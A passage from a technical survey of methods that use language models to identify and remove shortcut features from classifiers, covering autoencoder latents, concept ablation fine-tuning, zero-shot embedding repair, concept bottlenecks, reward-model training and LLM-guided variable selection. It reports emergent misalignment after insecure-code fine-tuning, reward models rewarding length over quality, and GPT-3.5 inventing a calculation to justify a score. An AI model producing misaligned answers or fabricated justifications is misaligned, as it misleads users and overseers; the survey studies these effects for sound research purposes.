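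Karvonen and colleagues also computed the scores with and without the judge's filter, and found a correlation of 0.81 between them. This correlation compares the scores of whole autoencoders rather than decisions about single latents, so a high value doesn't mean that the judge chooses latents about as well as a method that uses labels. Even a filter that rejected a random third of the latents from every autoencoder could produce a high correlation, because the good autoencoders would probably still score higher than the bad ones.

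The researchers could also choose latents without a judge. Like the data-driven selection in the original experiment, this method uses gender labels to find the latents that contribute most to predicting gender. The judge found most of these latents interpretable. Judging them is much easier than finding an unknown shortcut, because the label-based selection has already filled the list with gender latents and the prompt names gender as a concept to look for. A high correlation after such a selection shows only that the judge rarely makes a good list worse.

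The filter was somewhat useful, since a judge can reject latents whose passages have nothing in common. On a companion test without the judge, an autoencoder with random weights did relatively well, even though its latents had learned nothing.

To avoid the cost and possible biases of a language model judge, *SAEBench* (2025), a later benchmark suite from several of the same researchers, selects latents with a classifier trained on the shortcut. The resulting benchmark is the standard one adapted from SHIFT, but it requires the labels that SHIFT was meant to do without.

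That benchmark proved unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested it on artificial data whose true features were known, which made it possible to build a perfect autoencoder. At the standard setting, where the benchmark removes ten latents, the perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. When the benchmark removed 50 or more, better autoencoders tended to score lower. Chanin recommends against using it. One possible reason for these results is that the benchmark removes a fixed number of latents. A perfect autoencoder may need only one latent for the shortcut, in which case the benchmark also removes nine harmless ones. A judge could keep the benchmark from removing those nine, but Chanin tested only the version without a judge.

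### Removing a concept while the model learns

SHIFT repairs a classifier after it has learned the shortcut, whereas Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) blocks the unwanted concept during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower dataset. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues presented an early version at a workshop in *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (2025), and the full method at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*.

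The method begins with a search for directions in the model's activations that might stand for concepts. The researchers used either sparse autoencoders or principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. They read the text that activated each direction most strongly and marked the directions that stood for unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning, the program then projects those directions out of the activations x. For a single direction v of length 1, this means:

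$$x' = x - (v \cdot x)\,v$$

Suppose x is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8). Then v · x is 2, and x' is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. The model has to learn its task from what remains, so it gains nothing by relying on v.

The researchers tried CAFT on three tasks:

- **Pronouns.** The model completes a sentence with the pronoun that fits grammatically. In the training data, gender always goes with profession, so the model can use the profession instead of the grammar.
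- **Double multiple choice.** Each prompt contains two questions on different topics, with two sets of answers. The model should learn to answer one and ignore the other, but both fit the training data equally well.
- **Insecure code.** Researchers had found that a model fine-tuned to write code with security holes may also give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. The model should learn to write the code without the wider change.

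In the pronoun and multiple-choice tasks, the shortcut holds in every training example. The researchers tested the models on data where it was reversed, so a model that relied entirely on the shortcut would score 0%. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. In the workshop version, which used only autoencoder latents, it eliminated the shortcut in the pronoun task and succeeded in 10 of 16 double multiple-choice settings. One failure paired a question about subject-verb agreement with one about pronouns. The researchers found it hard to isolate latents for such closely related grammatical concepts, which supports the concern that SHIFT's usual test concepts are too easy to tell apart.

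On insecure code, CAFT reduced misaligned answers tenfold, according to *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, without making the model worse at the training task. A later comparison suggests that there was some cost. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, list these figures for a coding model with 32 billion parameters. Because the task is to write insecure code, a higher task score is better:

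| Method | Misaligned answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with autoencoder latents | 2.4% | 87.3% |

The model scored 39.9% before any fine-tuning, so CAFT kept about 83% of the improvement with PCA and 88% with latents.

For CAFT's main results, people interpreted the features. The researchers' selections reduced misalignment more than random directions did, and more than the directions that ranked highest before anyone interpreted them. This is better evidence for the value of judgment than SHIFT's random control. The researchers also tried automating the interpretation, which saved time but worked less well than their own reading. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that people must interpret the features again for each new model, and that CAFT's researchers tested it against emergent misalignment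 on only two models.

Blocking a direction also may not remove the concept, since the model may learn to represent it along another direction. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw signs of this with a related method, which blocks changes to the model's weights along a direction found from labeled answers. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6% after one pass through the training data to 3.3% after two.

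Their own proposal, GRASP, avoids labels. It fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way, finds the strongest direction in the resulting change to each weight matrix, and then repeats the fine-tuning from the start while blocking changes along those directions. In the coding experiment, the resulting model gave no misaligned answers and scored 92.3% on the task. GRASP assumes that the unwanted concept changes the weights much more strongly than the task does, so, like the error-based methods, it builds in a fixed judgment about what a shortcut looks like. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that users inspect the directions and decide from their knowledge of the subject whether to remove them, which would again require a person's judgment.

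### A language model as the judge of clinical features

In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) left the choice of latents entirely to a language model. Their classifiers read hospital discharge notes and predict whether a patient will die within 30 days of leaving. Such a classifier may learn from a note's layout or standard phrases, which can reflect a hospital's habits more than the patient's condition.

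The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, received the ten passages that activated each latent most. It described the latent, assigned it to one of seven categories and labeled it as related or unrelated to mortality. Mu and Chen ran this process three times. They removed a latent only if all three runs labeled it unrelated to mortality and classified it as an artifact of formatting or de-identification, which replaces names and other personal details with placeholders. They subtracted these latents from the activations while training the later layers of the classifier.

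This strict rule mattered because only 44% to 51% of the latents that at least one run labeled as artifacts passed it. Kappa between the runs was 0.71 to 0.81. But these figures measure only the model's consistency, and it could make the same mistake in every run. Mu and Chen did not compare the model's labels with those of clinicians. The model also labeled between 71% and 80% of all latents as related to mortality, which seems high. Passages from discharge notes nearly always mention some illness, so a judge can find a link to death in most of them.

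The classifiers improved on some measures. Mu and Chen made eight main comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning, and the improvement was statistically significant in these:

| Measure | Significant improvements |
|---|---|
| Ranking patients who died above those who survived (AUROC) | 4 of 8 |
| Precision across all levels of recall (PR-AUC) | 0 of 8 |
| F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at a fixed cut-off | 5 of 8 |
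| F1 score at a cut-off tuned for each classifier | 0 of 8 |

The better F1 scores at a fixed cut-off therefore seem to come largely from shifting the predicted probabilities, and a user could get the same effect by moving the cut-off. In the most favourable comparison, AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.858, while deleting the artifacts from the text before training gave 0.855. Deletion helped less consistently in other comparisons. In the biography experiment, deleting gendered words likewise achieved much of what SHIFT did.

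As a control, Mu and Chen removed equal numbers of artifact latents and mortality-related latents in one configuration. Removing artifacts improved the classifier and removing mortality-related latents made it worse, so the judge's categories contained information about which latents were useful. It is less clear that the artifacts were shortcuts. Mu and Chen also tested the classifiers on older notes, but these came from the same hospital, and they do not regard this as a test of distribution shift.

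Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model, so their results don't show what the strongest models of 2026 could do. A stronger judge would probably make fewer of the obvious reading errors that Karvonen and colleagues saw, but it would still have only five or ten passages to judge from and couldn't recover information missing from them.

### How many mistakes can a method tolerate?

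Li, Wu and colleagues (*Less is Enough*, 2026) measured what happens when a language model's relevance labels are wrong, though they used the labels to add training data rather than to remove features. GPT-4o mini labeled each autoencoder feature as relevant or irrelevant to a task, such as detecting toxic messages, based on the passages that activated it. They then identified the relevant features missing from the training data and used a language model to write new examples containing them.

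To test how much the labels matter, the researchers flipped 10% or 20% of them at random:

| Labels flipped | Overlap with the original list of missing features | Detection score (PR-AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 62.6% |
| 10% | 82.1% | 61.6% |
| 20% | 66.5% | 59.7% |

With 20% of the labels wrong, the score fell by about three points but stayed slightly above the best competing method's 58.8%. Choosing features at random gave only 50.6%, so the labels mattered. Two people checked samples of the features that GPT-4o mini had labeled relevant, and each confirmed 84% to 86% of them. They did not check the features it had labeled irrelevant, so they could not find false negatives, the error Karvonen's judge tended to make.

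This tolerance does not apply directly to removing shortcuts. When the labels guide new training data, an error omits one useful example or adds a useless one, and the other examples still help, but in ablation a single missed latent can let the shortcut back in. Suppose someone flips 20% of the labels at random in the original Pythia experiment, where the person judged 55 of 67 latents irrelevant. About 11 of the 55 irrelevant latents would stay, and about two of the 12 relevant ones would be removed. Many of the 11 would encode gender, and retraining could teach the classifier to use them again.

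Random flips are also a mild kind of error, because they affect strong and weak latents alike. If a judge makes 11 mistakes, all on latents for "she" and "her", most of the shortcut may remain. A judge that associates nursing with women could make those mistakes.

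## How else can a language model's judgment be built into a classifier?

SHIFT and its automated versions need a sparse autoencoder and access to the classifier's activations. A language model can also judge from a description of the task, without seeing the classifier's internals. It can name features to subtract from an image's representation, list the concepts that a classifier may use, or produce new examples that separate the intended features from the rest.

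### Subtracting what a language model calls spurious

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, turns an image or phrase into one list of numbers, its *embedding*, and gives images and phrases with similar content similar embeddings. This allows *zero-shot* classification, which requires no training on the task. An engineer embeds a phrase for each class, such as "a waterbird", and picks the class whose embedding has the largest inner product with the image's. The engineer has no training set to rebalance, but the classifier uses shortcuts that CLIP learned from its own training data. On Waterbirds, one version of CLIP classified 80.7% of all images correctly but only 27.9% of those in the worst group.

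Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, proposed a repair called RoboShot, which needs no labels and no training:

1. Ask a language model for the "biased/spurious differences" between the classes. For waterbirds and landbirds, it may answer "water background" and "land background".
2. Embed the two answers and subtract one embedding from the other. The result is a harmful direction v.
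3. Ask for the true differences, such as "short beak" and "long beak", and form a helpful direction u in the same way.
4. Remove the part of the image's embedding x that lies along v, then double the part that lies along u:

$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\,v, \qquad x'' = x' + \frac{x' \cdot u}{u \cdot u}\,u$$

CAFT removes directions with the same projection, but it finds them in activations that people have inspected, while RoboShot gets them from words.

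Adila and colleagues give the example of a landbird photographed over water. Let the first coordinate stand for water (negative for land) and the second for landbird (negative for waterbird). The image is x = (0.7, 0.3), the waterbird class is (0.4, −0.6) and the landbird class is (−0.4, 0.6). The directions v = (0.9, 0.1) and u = (0.1, 0.9) are imperfect. In the first step, x · v is 0.66 and v · v is 0.82, so the program subtracts 0.805 times v from x.

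| | Embedding | Waterbird score | Landbird score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.70, 0.30) | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| After removing v | (−0.02, 0.22) | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| After boosting u | (0.00, 0.43) | −0.26 | 0.26 |

In this example, removing v corrects the prediction as long as v's landbird component is less than three sevenths of its water component, which is the ratio of the two in the image. If v mixes the two equally, removing it makes the error worse, raising the waterbird score from 0.10 to 0.20.

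The general theory assumes that embeddings are sums of k perpendicular concepts. Each of the n directions contains a fixed amount γ of its target concept, plus random amounts of the others with mean zero and variance σ². If an image contains an amount α of a harmful concept, the expected amount A left afterwards satisfies:

$$|\mathbb{E}A| \le |\alpha|\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma^2}\,(k + n - 2)$$

If γ is the same for every direction and σ is a tenth of γ, at most 3% of the harmful concept remains with three concepts and two directions. With 500 concepts, the bound is five times the original amount, so it guarantees no reduction. Adila and colleagues confirmed on artificial data that RoboShot works well with noise of up to 10% to 20%, but those data had only three concepts. The theory also requires the judge's errors to be random. If a judge consistently names the wrong concept, its errors don't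 average out to zero.

On real images, the results varied a lot between models. AltCLIP and ALIGN are similar to CLIP, and all figures are percentages:

| Dataset and model | Worst group, before / after | Average, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, smaller CLIP | 27.9 / 54.4 | 80.7 / 82.0 |
| Waterbirds, larger CLIP | 27.3 / 45.2 | 88.7 / 79.9 |
| Waterbirds, AltCLIP | 35.8 / 54.8 | 90.1 / 78.5 |
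| Waterbirds, ALIGN | 50.3 / 41.0 | 72.0 / 50.9 |
| CelebA, smaller CLIP | 72.7 / 80.5 | 80.1 / 84.8 |

ALIGN got worse because its text embeddings hardly distinguish the harmful directions from the helpful ones. Even the best worst-group result on Waterbirds is below the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues got from an ordinary classifier, though they trained it on thousands of labeled images.

The quality of the judge mattered. ChatGPT supplied the directions used for these results. Adila and colleagues also tried three weaker language models on four image datasets, using the smaller CLIP model. Across the twelve combinations of language model and dataset, worst-group accuracy improved in six, fell in five and stayed the same in one.

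Even a correct answer from the judge can produce a poor direction. CLIP's embedding of "land" also reflects things that often appear with land, such as sky and cattle. When Adila and colleagues used only the words "land" and "water", worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose only from 29.6% to 31.5%. They then asked a language model for many concepts related to each word and averaged the embeddings, which raised the accuracy to 55.1%.

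*Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) criticises RoboShot for relying on fragile answers from a language model and for distorting the arrangement of the embeddings. Its method compares each image with a small balanced set of reference images, so it needs some of the data that RoboShot avoids. *SAGE* (2025) favours phrasings of the class names that give the classes clearly different scores. It needs no reference images, no list of shortcuts and no judgment about what any feature means.

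### Restricting the classifier to written concepts

RoboShot leaves any shortcut that nobody has named in the embedding. A *concept bottleneck* avoids this by scoring the input on a list of readable concepts and basing the prediction only on those scores. The keyword method in *Sparse Feature Circuits* was a simple version, in which a person chose twenty keywords. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, had a language model write the concepts for chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. Their method, KnoBo, has three stages:

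1. **Writing the concepts.** A program searches 5.5 million medical articles for passages about each class. GPT-4 turns them into questions such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?", which become the next search terms, until there are 150 concepts.
2. **Detecting them.** A second language model reads the doctors' reports that accompany a separate collection of 377,110 X-rays and decides whether each report implies the concept. These answers serve as labels for training a small detector for each concept. The skin photographs had no reports, so a language model that can read images wrote captions for them.
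3. **Combining them.** A linear layer predicts the diagnosis from the detectors' outputs. A language model also gives the expected sign of each weight, and training penalises weights that don't match:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \frac{1}{N N_C}\sum_{y,c}\left|\tanh(w_{y,c}) - p_{y,c}\right|$$

L_pred is the ordinary prediction loss, N is the number of classes and N_C is the number of concepts. The weight of concept c for class y is w, and p is +1 if the concept should count towards the class and −1 if it should count against it. The tanh function maps each weight to a value between −1 and 1. When p is +1, a weight of 2 adds 0.04 to the sum, while a weight of −0.5 adds 1.46.

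Yang and colleagues tested KnoBo on ten datasets that they had made ambiguous on purpose. In training, one class came entirely from one group of patients, such as men, and the other class from another group, such as women. In the test, they reversed the pairing, so a classifier that relied only on the shortcut would score 0%, and guessing would score 50%. The table gives the average accuracy over five datasets of each kind, in percent:

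| Classifier | X-rays, same pairing | X-rays, reversed | Skin, same pairing | Skin, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuned network | 96.7 | 17.0 | 95.6 | 47.6 |
| LaBo, an earlier concept bottleneck | 93.5 | 34.8 | 89.9 | 51.4 |
| KnoBo's concepts plus direct access to image features | 95.2 | 30.6 | 92.2 | 52.0 |
| Network trained to detect KnoBo's concepts, without the bottleneck | 86.9 | 55.1 | 88.9 | 59.1 |
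| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 86.0 | 70.5 |

The restriction matters because, as the third row shows, a classifier with the same concepts went back to the shortcut when it could also use the image features directly. LaBo also has a language model write concepts, but then uses the training data to help choose among them. Yang and colleagues think this lets the shortcut influence the choice. But LaBo also detects concepts differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

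On X-rays, the bottleneck contributed less than the detectors' training. A network that learned to detect the same concepts but predicted from all its internal features scored only 3.7 points lower than KnoBo on the reversed data, compared with 11.4 points lower on skin photographs.

KnoBo therefore needs outside data, though not group labels or balanced data for the task. The separate X-rays help because they lack the artificial link between patient group and diagnosis found in the training data. The medical articles mattered less. When GPT-4 wrote the X-ray concepts without the articles, average accuracy across the same and reversed pairings was 72.9%, compared with 74.3% with them. On skin photographs, the articles made almost no difference.

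A classifier built on good concepts can still use the shortcut. On the reversed X-rays, KnoBo scored 38.8% when the shortcut was age, which is worse than guessing, and 45.3% when it was the patient's position. A detector for a lung condition may also respond to signs of old age, and the linear layer can then use it to estimate age. Researchers call this *leakage*. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which the score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict that a person is male. The paper detects leakage by checking whether the scores of irrelevant concepts predict the label better than the true values of those concepts do.

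Two medical students rated samples of KnoBo's X-ray concepts from 1 to 4. The concepts averaged 3.70 for relevance to diagnosis but 2.77 for whether someone could verify them from the image. So the language model was better at naming relevant concepts than at naming ones that a detector could learn. The restriction can also lower accuracy when there is no deliberate shortcut. On ordinary skin datasets, KnoBo scored 78.1% and the fine-tuned network scored 84.3%.

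### Writing examples that differ only in what matters

A language model can write training examples that show a classifier which features to use, instead of limiting which features it can use. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) did this for reward models in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. A *reward model* scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which raters preferred one to the other. If raters usually preferred longer or better formatted answers, it may learn to score length or formatting instead of quality.

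In their method, Crome, a language model first names the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factuality and relevance. It then writes two kinds of additional training pairs:

- **Causal pairs.** The language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one attribute while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
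- **Neutral pairs.** A program attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie.

Suppose a reward model is given a question about how to bake bread and two answers about tax law, one long and one short. Neither answer is useful, so if the model prefers the longer one, it must be responding to something irrelevant. The same reasoning applies to any surface difference between the two answers, including differences that nobody has noticed.

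The reward model gives each pair a score difference Δ. For pairs with a preferred answer, the loss is −log σ(Δ), where σ(Δ) is the predicted probability that the better answer wins. For ties, it is:

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

This is smallest, at 0.69, when both answers get the same score. It is 1.13 when the scores differ by 2, whichever answer scores higher.

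Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a public set of preferences, plus pairs written by Gemini 2.0 Flash. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the version based on Gemma-2-9B chose the better answer 87.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. The largest gain was on safety questions, where accuracy rose from 77.5% to 87.1%.

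A second test, reWordBench, changes the wording or layout of the answers, or adds irrelevant text, without changing the meaning. Crome did best on 21 of 23 kinds of change. It led RRM by about seven points on this test, but it already led by about five on the unaltered test, so most of the lead did not come from resistance to these changes. From the unaltered test to reWordBench, Crome's accuracy fell by 19.8% of its original value and RRM's by 21.5%.

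The causal pairs may also pass on Gemini's knowledge of what a good answer looks like. To check this, Srivastava and colleagues had a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, write the pairs. The resulting reward model scored 85.2% on RewardBench, still above RRM. But Gemma-3-27B is three times the size of the reward model, so it could have passed on knowledge too. The results with neutral pairs are better evidence that the method reduces shortcuts, because every version that included some did better than the version with causal pairs alone.

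Neutral pairs have two weaknesses. A reward model could learn to ignore length only when both answers are irrelevant, and still reward it when they are relevant. The tie label can also be wrong; for example, an answer with instructions for making a weapon is worse than a harmless one, whatever the question was.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried neutral pairs in which both answers address the question. In one version, a language model rewrote the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping its own style. This version did best on reWordBench, but it depends on the rewrite getting the content right, whereas attaching an unrelated question requires no rewriting.

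The Crome paper's theoretical analysis suggests why the method doesn't need a list of shortcuts. With perfect edits to the causal attributes, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant attributes, so going from 100 irrelevant attributes to 10,000 roughly doubles the examples needed. The proof assumes that changing a causal attribute never changes an irrelevant one. This is often false, since making an answer more thorough usually makes it longer.

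### Rewriting the input with every value of the shortcut

Crome requires training, which many users of a language model can't do. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, repair the predictions of a finished model instead. Their method, CTTA, makes *counterfactual edits*, rewritten examples in which one feature is changed and the rest is meant to stay the same. Researchers also use such edits to test classifiers. For a biography, CTTA writes one version about a man and one about a woman, runs the classifier on both, and takes a weighted average:

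$$f(x) = \sum_s w_s(x)\, M(\tau(x, s))$$

Here τ(x, s) is the input x rewritten with shortcut value s, M is the classifier's predicted probability, and the weights w add up to 1. The prediction no longer depends on the person's original gender, as long as the edits are accurate and the weights don't depend on that gender either.

The choice of weights affects how confident the predictions are. Suppose the training data has equal numbers of attorneys and paralegals, 95% of the attorneys are men, and 95% of the paralegals are women. Suppose also that the description of someone's work makes it 70% likely that they are a paralegal. A classifier that has learned the training data perfectly would put the probability of paralegal at 10.9% for the male version of the description and 97.8% for the female version. The plain average is 54%, which favors the right occupation but is too uncertain. The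 ideal weights are the probabilities of each gender given the description of the work, here 32% for male and 68% for female, which give the correct 70%.

Matton and colleagues prove that any fixed weights still rank the examples in the ideal order, under their assumptions about the data and the edits. They estimate the ideal weights from the probability the language model assigns to each rewritten text. Their final method checks, without labels, whether these estimates look reliable. If they don't, it gives every version the same weight.

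They tested six language models on two tasks. One was to tell attorneys from paralegals, with gender as the shortcut. The other was to judge whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, with the user's stated opinion as the shortcut. They fine-tuned the models on data with a strong link between shortcut and label, then reversed the link in the test. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

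| Task and what the model learned to predict | No repair | CTTA | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, text and label | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation, label only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Maths, text and label | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Maths, label only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |

CTTA came close to balanced training on occupations, but the test may have been too easy. There were few male paralegals, so the researchers created most of those in the test by having Claude Opus rewrite biographies of women. Claude Opus also made the edits for CTTA. Any hint of gender it missed when creating the test would still suggest the person's original gender, and so usually the correct occupation. Biographies of real male paralegals might be harder.

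The edits on maths were exact because the opinion was a single sentence at the end. But when the models had learned to predict only the label, CTTA's accuracy was 52%, compared with 72% after balanced training. Removing the opinion could not make up for what the models had failed to learn about judging solutions.

CTTA made predictions worse when the link between shortcut and label stayed the same as in training. For models that had learned both text and label, AUROC fell from 0.961 to 0.725 on maths and from 0.988 to 0.921 on occupations. So before using CTTA, someone has to judge whether the link will change.

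### Naming the shortcut or naming the intended features

These methods require different knowledge from the judge. In CTTA, the user names the shortcut and a language model only carries out the edits.

| Method | What someone must name | What happens if they miss one |
|---|---|---|
| RoboShot | Shortcuts and intended features | A missed shortcut stays in the embedding |
| CTTA | The shortcut and all its values | A missed shortcut still affects predictions |
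| KnoBo | Intended features | The classifier loses some useful information |
| Crome | Intended features | The original preferences may still teach it |

A judge that lists shortcuts has to find all the important ones. If a dataset has five and the judge has an independent 80% chance of listing each, it has only a 33% chance of listing all five. If the judge instead lists intended features, it can miss one of five and still leave the classifier with four.

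Intended features are also easier to know in advance than shortcuts, so naming them works well when the shortcuts are unknown. A language model asked for spurious differences between X-rays with and without pneumonia might suggest the patient's age or position, but it could hardly guess the hospital's metal token, which is specific to one dataset. Medical texts describe the signs of pneumonia in the lungs, so the model can list these without knowing about the token.

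As in the biographies, the intended features need not be causes. KnoBo's concepts, for example, are mostly signs of disease. Crome calls its attributes causal, but factuality is also part of what makes an answer good, so asking about meaning would give the same result.

Naming the intended features is not enough if the classifier can still use everything else. In RoboShot's tests with the smaller CLIP on Waterbirds, boosting helpful directions alone raised worst-group accuracy from 27.9% to 30.2%, while removing harmful directions alone raised it to 50.4%. KnoBo therefore blocks other information, and Crome trains the reward model to ignore it.

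If the shortcut is known and easy to isolate, like the user's opinion in the maths task, naming it is simpler. The classifier also keeps its other features, including useful ones that a judge might not have listed.

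## How well do language models choose predictors from variable names?

Much of the data that hospitals and banks use for prediction comes in tables, with columns such as "blood pressure" or "monthly income". A language model can judge a column from its name, without having to interpret images or internal activations. But researchers have mostly asked models which columns predict the outcome rather than which ones a classifier should use. The two questions differ because shortcut features also predict the outcome in the training data.

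### Selecting variables without seeing the data

Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024), in *LLM-Select*, gave language models a description of a prediction task and the names of the available variables. They asked for the best predictors in three ways:

- **Scoring.** The model sees one variable at a time and rates its importance from 0 to 1.
- **Ranking.** The model sees the whole list and puts it in order.
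- **Sequential choice.** The model picks one variable at a time. After each pick, a program trains a classifier on the variables chosen so far and reports its accuracy to the model, so this version does get some information from the data.

The researchers then trained a simple regression on the top 10% of the variables, the top 20%, and so on. They compared the results with random selection and with ten methods that choose variables from the data. One was the LASSO, a regression that drives many coefficients to zero with the same kind of penalty that CircuitLasso uses.

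The experiments used 14 small datasets, seven with yes-or-no outcomes and seven with numerical ones. The table shows the yes-or-no tasks. Each figure is roughly the average AUROC over the different numbers of variables. An asterisk marks datasets published after the models' training data ended.

| Task | GPT-4, scoring | Best data-driven method | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.756 | 0.750 | 0.697 |
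| Opening a term deposit | 0.869 | 0.885 | 0.741 |
| Financial distress | 0.750 | 0.789 | 0.704 |
| Reoffending | 0.819 | 0.829 | 0.769 |
| Diabetes | 0.781 | 0.786 | 0.727 |
| Car price above $30,000* | 0.887 | 0.920 | 0.786 |
| YouTube channel above 20 million subscribers* | 0.847 | 0.826 | 0.695 |

GPT-4 beat random selection on all seven tasks and the best data-driven method on two. The second comparison is demanding because the best method differs from task to task, and nobody would know beforehand which to use. GPT-4 beat the ordinary LASSO on three tasks. Smaller models were less reliable. In predicting basketball players' points per game, the average error was about 0.16 points with the predictors GPT-4 chose, 1.07 with those the smallest Llama 2 model chose, and 1.18 with random ones.

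GPT-4 also scored variables for seven larger tasks with about 3,000 features each. Four used a US census survey. The other three used MIMIC-IV, a database of patients at a Boston hospital, and involved predicting whether an intensive care patient had a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or heart failure. With only the top 30% of variables kept, GPT-4's choices did best overall on the census tasks. On the hospital tasks, they matched one of the strongest data-driven methods and clearly beat random selection.

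Jeong and colleagues suggest using such scores to decide which data to collect. No data exist at that stage, so someone has to judge variables by their meaning anyway, as clinicians do when they choose predictors for a new risk model.

### A correct answer can be a shortcut

Asking a model which variables predict a label is different from asking which ones are causal, stable or part of the label's meaning. A model asked what predicts whether someone is a nurse would be right to name gender. Asked about heart failure, it would be right to name a drug that doctors prescribe only after diagnosing it. Like a chest drain on an X-ray, the drug would be a shortcut because it is a treatment that follows the diagnosis.

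A model may use causal reasoning without being prompted to. GPT-4 gave "number of times pregnant" a score of 0.7 as a predictor of diabetes, with the explanation that hormonal changes in pregnancy make the body more resistant to insulin. But such explanations are weak evidence of how a model arrives at its scores. GPT-3.5 gave the same variable 0.6, and when the researchers asked for the calculation, it produced a made-up one that added 0.5 for a starting value and 0.2 for medical knowledge, then "normalized" the sum from 0.7 to 0.6.

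*LLM-Select* does not test performance under distribution shift. The researchers split each small dataset at random into training and test data, so any shortcut works equally well in both, and a judge scores better by choosing the shortcut than by rejecting it. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when selection bias makes the data disagree with what the variable names suggest. But someone trying to remove a shortcut consults a judge because of this disagreement. If a hospital's patients are unusual, a judge that ignores their peculiarities will look worse at that hospital and may do better elsewhere.

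The standard prompt also doesn't tell the model where people will use the classifier. Adding background about the dataset helped GPT-4 only slightly, but a random split leaves little for such information to improve.

### Turning the model's judgment into penalties

If a program selects variables only by name, a bad answer from the language model goes straight into the classifier. Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Lasso*, use the data to limit this risk. The language model gives each variable a penalty, with low penalties for variables it considers predictive, and the LASSO takes these penalties into account:

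$$\min_{\beta}\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i}(y_i-\beta_0-x_i^\top\beta)^2+\lambda\sum_{j} w_j\lvert\beta_j\rvert, \qquad w_j = v_j^{\,\eta}$$

Here yᵢ is the outcome for example i, xᵢ contains its variables, β₀ is a constant and β contains the coefficients. The first term measures the prediction error. In the second term, λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, vⱼ is the language model's penalty for variable j, and η controls how much vⱼ affects the weights. When η is 0, every weight w is 1, and the method is the ordinary LASSO. A larger η widens the gaps between the weights.

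The program chooses η by *cross-validation*. It repeatedly trains on part of the training data, measures the error on the rest, and keeps the value of η with the lowest error.

Suppose a regression predicts pneumonia from two variables, the hospital's metal token and signs of disease in the lungs. Let the two be uncorrelated and scaled so that each has a sum of squares of 1. Without a penalty, the coefficients would be 0.6 for the token and 0.5 for the lung signs. The LASSO moves each coefficient towards zero by λw, stopping at zero. Let λ be 0.2, and suppose the language model correctly gives the token a larger penalty, with w = 3 for the token and w = 1 for the lung signs. In the table, "added error" is the sum of the squared differences between the coefficients and the best ones for the patients in question. At the new hospital, the token carries no information, so its best coefficient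 is 0.

| | Token | Lung signs | Added error, same hospitals | Added error, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0, model's opinion ignored | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| η = 1, model's opinion used | 0 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

Using the model's judgment removes the token and cuts the added error at the new hospital to a fifth. But the validation patients come from the same hospitals as the training patients, where the token still helps prediction. Removing it makes predictions worse on these data, so cross-validation chooses η = 0 and puts the token back, even though the model correctly identified it as a shortcut.

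Zhang and colleagues say that their method can never do worse than the ordinary LASSO. This guarantee covers only cross-validation error, so it doesn't extend to a new hospital.

The outcome is different when the data are fully ambiguous. Suppose the token and the lung signs are identical in every training example, and either alone would have a coefficient of 0.6. With η = 1, the LASSO puts the whole remaining coefficient of 0.4 on the lung signs because their penalty is smaller. With η = 0, it can divide the 0.4 between the two variables in any way. Both settings have the same validation error, so the language model's judgment can determine which variable is used if the program breaks ties in favor of the larger η. With real data, the errors will rarely tie exactly. A metal token is easier to detect reliably than a faint shadow on a lung, and even a small difference in measurement quality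 would make cross-validation favor the token.

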